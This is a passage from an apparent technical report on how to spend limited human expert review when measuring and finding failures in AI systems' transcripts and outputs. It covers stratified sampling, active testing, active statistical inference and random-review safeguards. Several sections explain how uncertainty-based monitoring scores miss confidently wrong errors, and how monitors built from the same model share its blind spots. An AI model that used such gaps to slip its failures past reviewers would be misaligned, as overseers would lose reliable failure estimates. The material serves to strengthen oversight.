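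The most precise plan follows a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Each group gets a number of reviews proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a failure rate p. The product is 9,500 × 0.0995 = 945 for the routine transcripts and 500 × 0.458 = 229 for the flagged ones, so the developer reviews 161 routine transcripts and 39 flagged ones. Random review would need about 347 transcripts for the same precision. The rule depends on the failure rates, so the developer has to guess them or estimate them from a first batch.

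To find as many failures as possible, the expert should read only flagged transcripts, much as the lawyers using continuous active learning read the documents most likely to be relevant. She will find about 60 failures, but she will learn nothing about the 95 failures in the routine transcripts, which make up 39 percent of all failures.

The same conflict arises when developers test an automatic grader against expert labels. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example with 950 routine items, 30 borderline ones and 20 defects. A sample of 100 with the same proportions contains two defects, so one missed defect changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 items of each kind, drawn from a larger collection, one miss would change it by 2.5 points. The developer would then have to reweight the groups to estimate how the grader performs overall.

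Choosing good training examples is a different task from measuring or finding failures. If most of the 60 failures are versions of one mistake, a model may learn little from them after the first few, though each still counts fully towards the failure rate. A model learning to recognise failures also needs harmless transcripts that resemble failures, but reviewing those is wasted effort when the goal is to find failures.

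Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested ways of choosing training examples from records of simulated household tasks. They inserted a fault into each record, such as a misidentified object or a new rule that blocked a later action. They then trained a random forest to identify the affected part of the system, who or what was responsible, and the mechanism of the fault. It reached an average F1 score of 0.65 with 300 records chosen by uncertainty, compared with 400 chosen at random. With more labels, both methods levelled off near 0.66.

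This is a saving of 25 percent, averaged over three runs. But the program that inserted the faults also supplied the labels, so the experiment didn't measure anybody's reviewing time.

### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, studied which cases to label when the only aim is to measure a finished model's average loss. The loss is the penalty for an error on one case, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Labelling only the cases the model is least certain about would overestimate its average loss, because those cases tend to be harder than average. Kossen and colleagues therefore drew cases at random with unequal probabilities, and corrected for this with the weights that Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth had developed for training.

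Ideally, each case's probability of being drawn would be proportional to its loss. Suppose four cases have losses of 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the average is 1. The system draws the third case with probability 1/4 and the fourth with probability 3/4, then divides the loss by four times that probability. This gives 1/(4 × 1/4) = 1 for the third case and 3/(4 × 3/4) = 1 for the fourth, so a single label gives the exact average. If all four cases were equally likely to be drawn, a single label would give an estimate of 0, 1 or 3.

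Nobody knows the losses in advance, so a second model, called the surrogate, has to predict them. For numerical labels and squared error, the probability of choosing a case is proportional to

(f − m)² + v,

where f is the prediction of the model under test, and m and v are the mean and variance of the label according to the surrogate. The first term is large when the two models disagree, and the second when the surrogate is uncertain. If the model under test acts as its own surrogate, f and m are the same and the first term is always zero. The system then has to rely entirely on the model's own uncertainty to find its mistakes.

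The variance v includes label noise, which most rules for choosing training examples are designed to avoid. But transcripts on which experts disagree affect a model's average loss, so a good test has to include them. In one of Kossen and colleagues' experiments, BALD, which ignores label noise, was worse at choosing test cases than a rule that favours cases with uncertain predictions.

Active testing was evaluated on image classifiers, using data sets with known labels. With 50,000 training examples and an ensemble as the surrogate, it needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler data sets and about half as many on CIFAR-100.

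### Active statistical inference

Later work uses a model's predictions in the estimate as well as in choosing the cases. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, proposed a method for estimating averages and other statistics of a population, such as the share of transcripts that contain a failure. Let fᵢ be the model's prediction for case i, yᵢ the expert's label, and πᵢ the probability that the system sends the case to the expert. The estimated average over n cases is

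(1/n) Σᵢ [ fᵢ + ξᵢ(yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ ],

where ξᵢ is 1 if the expert labels the case and 0 if she does not. The estimate starts from the model's predictions for all n cases and then corrects them with the errors that the expert finds. Dividing by πᵢ is the inverse-probability weighting described earlier, and it makes the estimate right on average however bad the predictions are, provided that no πᵢ is zero.

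The part of the variance that depends on the selection is the average of (yᵢ − fᵢ)²/πᵢ, divided by n. It is smallest when πᵢ is proportional to the typical size of the model's error, √E[(yᵢ − fᵢ)²]. In the transcript example, suppose the model predicts 0.01 for every routine transcript and 0.30 for every flagged one. The typical errors are then 0.0995 and 0.458, so each flagged transcript should be 4.6 times as likely to be reviewed as a routine one. With 200 reviews, the probability of review is 7.8 percent for a flagged transcript and 1.7 percent for a routine one, which again gives about 39 flagged and 161 routine reviews. Neyman's rule is a special case in which the model makes only two different predictions. A model that predicts a separate failure probability for each transcript could do better.

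Zrnic and Candès tested the method on three data sets by hiding labels they already had. In a survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election, they estimated how many people approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. Their method needed over 85 percent fewer responses than a random sample analysed without a model, but only about 25 percent fewer than a random sample analysed with the same predictions. If the plain random sample takes 1,000 responses, the predictions reduce this to roughly 200, and choosing whom to ask reduces it to about 150.

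Most of the saving therefore came from the predictions, just as most of the work saved in literature screening came from having any ranking at all. Selection helped more in census data on age and income, where it saved over 60 percent of the labels compared with using the same predictions and selecting at random. In a study of protein structures it saved 20 to 25 percent. These figures exclude the labels used to train the predictive model. For the survey and the census, Zrnic and Candès trained it on half of the data and left that half out of the analysis.

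They also tried starting with a model trained on only ten survey responses, but selection based on this model did worse than random selection. When they retrained the model after every 100 new responses, the method needed about 30 to 35 percent fewer responses than random selection. But the random version kept using the original model, so some of this gain probably came from better predictions rather than better selection.

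Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, adapted the selection to quantities that compare two groups. In one test, they used chest X-rays to estimate how the odds of an enlarged heart differ between patients above and below 40. Fewer of the patients are under 40, and the model may be less accurate for them, so a rule that minimises the error in each group separately doesn't minimise the error in the comparison. A developer who wants to know whether an AI system fails more often in one language than in another would face the same problem.

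Their method, OPAL, learns a smooth curve that converts the model's uncertainty about a case into the probability of labelling it, instead of assuming the two are proportional. On the X-rays, its estimates were about as precise as those from a random sample with nearly three times as many labels and no model. This improvement again comes from both the model's predictions and the choice of cases to label, but OPAL also did better than the proportional rule and random selection with the same predictions.

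### Dividing reviews among tasks

A company may use AI for dozens of tasks and have one team of people to check all of them. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied how to divide a budget of human labels among such tasks to estimate an average for each. They define a task's difficulty A as the variance left in the human labels after the best use of the AI's predictions. If a task has importance w and each of its labels costs c, Neyman's rule gives it a number of labels proportional to √(wA/c).

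Since the difficulties are unknown at first, the method starts with a few labels for every task. Each further label goes to the task with the highest value of

wA/(cn²),

where n is the number of labels the task already has. An average based on n labels has variance A/n, and one more label lowers this by roughly A/n². The method uses a deliberately high estimate of A for tasks with few labels, so that a task that looks easy by chance doesn't go unchecked.

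In simulations with 100 tasks, this needed 17.9 to 22.7 percent fewer labels than dividing the budget equally. In a real survey with 68 questions, where a language model predicted each person's answers, it needed at most 4.5 percent fewer, probably because the questions differed less in difficulty. Even large differences in difficulty may save little, because the rule divides labels in proportion to the square root of difficulty. Suppose one task has a difficulty of 0.04 and another is four times as difficult, at 0.16. With n labels each, their variances add up to 0.2/n. The best division gives the second task twice as many labels as the first, which reduces the total to 0.18/n. Reaching the same total variance as the equal division would therefore take only 10 percent fewer labels.

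Ye and colleagues found larger gains in artificial scenarios where importance and cost also varied. When all three factors varied together, the error was up to 40 percent lower than under equal division. These scenarios may describe many companies better, since an error in a medical summary can matter far more than one in a product description. The method only measures how well the AI performs on each task and does not search for individual failures.

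### Experts who each know one field

Some tasks require more knowledge than any single expert has. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy with judgments of this kind. Each question has K possible answers, each belonging to one specialist's field. A randomly chosen specialist says only whether the answer in her field is correct.

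Usually she says no, which rules out one wrong answer. If the AI gave that same answer, it was wrong. If it gave another answer, it may be right or wrong. Because the specialist was chosen at random, a wrong answer by the AI matches the rejected one with probability 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of questions on which the AI avoided the rejected answer, its accuracy can be estimated as

(K − 1)q − (K − 2).

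For example, an AI that answers 80 percent of four-option questions correctly will give the rejected answer on a third of the remaining 20 percent, or 6.7 percent of all questions. Then q is 0.933, and the formula gives 3 × 0.933 − 2 = 0.8.

These judgments contain less information than full answers. If an AI chooses among K options with accuracy A, it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A judgments to match the precision of one full answer. That is 3.5 judgments with four options and 80 percent accuracy, and 71 with 16 options and 20 percent accuracy. Yin and colleagues saw this effect when they asked a language model to classify financial reports into 16 industries. Estimates based only on rejections varied widely, but adding a few full answers reduced the variation. They simulated all the specialists from benchmarks with known answers, so the experiments don't show how often real specialists would wrongly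 reject a case in their own field.

Developers can test a single AI system more efficiently by matching the specialist to the system's answer than by choosing specialists at random. If the AI diagnoses a heart condition, a cardiologist's yes or no shows whether it is right, so one judgment is as useful as a full answer. This follows from Yin and colleagues' assumption that specialists can both confirm and reject answers in their field. The advantage of random assignment is that the labels don't depend on the system's answers, so developers can reuse them to test another system.

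### When the score is confidently wrong

Apart from this random assignment of specialists, all these methods use a score to decide where experts should look. As an example of how this can fail, Amodei and colleagues described a classifier that makes a wrong diagnosis so confidently that the case isn't flagged for a person to check. They had seen the same kind of error in speech recognition systems, which performed very poorly on noisy recordings but were often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions. Researchers sometimes call such errors unknown unknowns, because the score gives no sign of a problem.

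Experts who read only the cases with the highest uncertainty scores never see the errors the system makes confidently. If experts are instead measuring the failure rate and every case has some chance of review, their estimate remains right on average but can be very imprecise.

Suppose the score gives one of the 10,000 transcripts a 0.1 percent chance of review, and the model predicts no failure but the transcript contains one. If the expert reads it, it counts as 1,000 failures and raises the estimated rate by 10 percentage points; otherwise it adds nothing. Its contribution is correct on average, but in any single review the estimate is either slightly too low or much too high.

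Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, observed this problem in the same election survey. When the model had little training data, choosing respondents by its uncertainty gave less precise estimates than choosing them at random, and the precision varied much more between trials. They also used GPT-4o to label news articles, news headlines and online requests, and sent people the texts for which it reported low confidence. Its reported confidence was often too high, so some texts it had mislabelled had very little chance of review. As a result, uncertainty-based selection often produced wide confidence intervals.

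In that experiment, GPT-4o was both the system under review and the source of the score. This arrangement needs no second model, but a system that misunderstands a case can also misjudge how likely it is to be wrong about it. The score may also change whenever developers update the system. If a new version makes different mistakes, or reports more confidence in the same ones, the failure rates that experts found among the old version's flagged and routine transcripts may no longer apply.

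### Scores that make different mistakes

Scoring test cases with a different kind of model may reveal some errors that the tested model makes confidently. Kossen and colleagues tried this with two image classifiers, each trained on only 250 examples. For one of them, a standard neural network, choosing test cases by its own uncertainty did worse than random sampling. Choosing them with a separate surrogate network of the same design did better than random sampling if the surrogate was retrained on the test labels as they came in. The best surrogate was a random forest, a very different kind of model, although it wasn't clearly more accurate than the network.

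The other classifier was a Bayesian network designed to estimate its own uncertainty well. These estimates were already a useful guide, and the random forest did no better. A different surrogate therefore helps most when the system's own confidence is unreliable, but developers may not know whether it is.

Combining several models also helped. On CIFAR-100, the tested network's own uncertainty underestimated the loss on some images by orders of magnitude, while an ensemble avoided most of these errors. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of five small networks was a better surrogate than one larger network. Gleave and Irving's results for language models were less encouraging because their ensemble members all started from the same pretrained model and seemed to share its mistakes. A set of monitors fine-tuned from the same model as the system under review might have the same weakness.

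The transcript example shows how much the independence of a second score could matter. The first score flags 150 of the 245 failures, or 61 percent, and misses 95. If the second score also catches 61 percent and makes its mistakes independently, it flags about 58 of those 95 and leaves 37. If it makes the same mistakes as the first, it flags none of the 95. Real scores probably fall in between, because some failures are hard for any model to recognise. The second score will also flag additional harmless transcripts, which take up some of the expert's time.

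Kossen and colleagues' evidence comes from image classifiers in 2021, which were much smaller than current language models. It supports the general idea that a different model can be more useful than a better one, but it doesn't show which differences matter for judging an AI agent's transcripts. A developer can check this only by having experts review some transcripts that neither score flagged.

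### Reserving some reviews for random selection

Mixing in some random selection protects against confident errors even when nobody knows where they are. Zrnic and Candès averaged two probabilities of review, one based on uncertainty and one equal for all cases. In the transcript example, the equal probability is 2 percent. If each counts for half, every transcript has at least a 1 percent chance of review, so one unexpected failure counts as at most 100 failures and raises the estimated rate by at most 1 percentage point instead of 10.

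This protection increases the standard error only slightly when the score is good. Averaging the 161 to 39 split with a random one gives about 175 routine transcripts and 25 flagged ones, which raises the standard error from 0.83 to 0.85 points. Purely random review gives 1.09 points.

Li and colleagues developed a way to choose the proportions of the mixture from the data. Their system first collects some labels and uses them to estimate where the model makes large errors. It then looks for the mixture with the lowest estimated variance, allowing for mistakes in these error estimates. When it had few labels, it chose nearly random selection, and it relied more on the score as labels accumulated.

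In the election survey, the census data and the three tasks with GPT-4o, this method was essentially never less precise than random or uncertainty-based selection, and sometimes much more precise than both. The formal guarantee holds only for large samples and accurate error estimates. The user must also decide how wrong the error estimates could be, and a poor choice can make the selection too random or not random enough. Still, these results are the most direct evidence that a random component is worth including when the quality of the score is uncertain.

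Other methods include a similar safeguard. Kossen and colleagues gave every test case a minimum probability of selection, OpenAI's moderation team always labelled some randomly chosen texts, and Plaut and colleagues' algorithm for asking for help includes occasional random queries.

When the main purpose is to find failures, including a random share has a more noticeable drawback. If the expert reads 140 flagged transcripts and 60 routine ones chosen at random, she should expect to find about 43 failures, compared with 60 if all 200 are flagged. In return, she can estimate the overall failure rate with a standard error of 1.24 percentage points, and she may find a kind of failure that the score doesn't detect.

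The size of the random share limits that chance. With 60 routine transcripts and a failure rate of 1 percent, she has a 45 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If she finds none, she can be 95 percent confident only that the rate among routine transcripts is below about 4.9 percent, which would still allow more than 450 failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, she would have to read 299 random routine transcripts without finding a failure. A small random share can therefore reveal a common problem quickly but may miss a very rare one for a long time. If the system and its tasks stay the same, the developer can combine the random reviews from several weeks to get a better estimate.

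Random review also can't correct the expert's own mistakes. Suppose she recognises every failure but wrongly reports one in 1 percent of harmless transcripts. The measured failure rate among routine transcripts would then be about 2 percent, twice the true rate, however many she reads. People's answers can also vary a lot when the same question is repeated. In Ye and colleagues' survey, answers to the same questions in two waves had an average agreement of 0.82, where 1 means identical answers. Opinions may be less stable than judgments about whether an AI system failed, but when failures are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can distort the measured rate. A second expert could quickly recheck the failures reported among routine transcripts, since there would be only a few.
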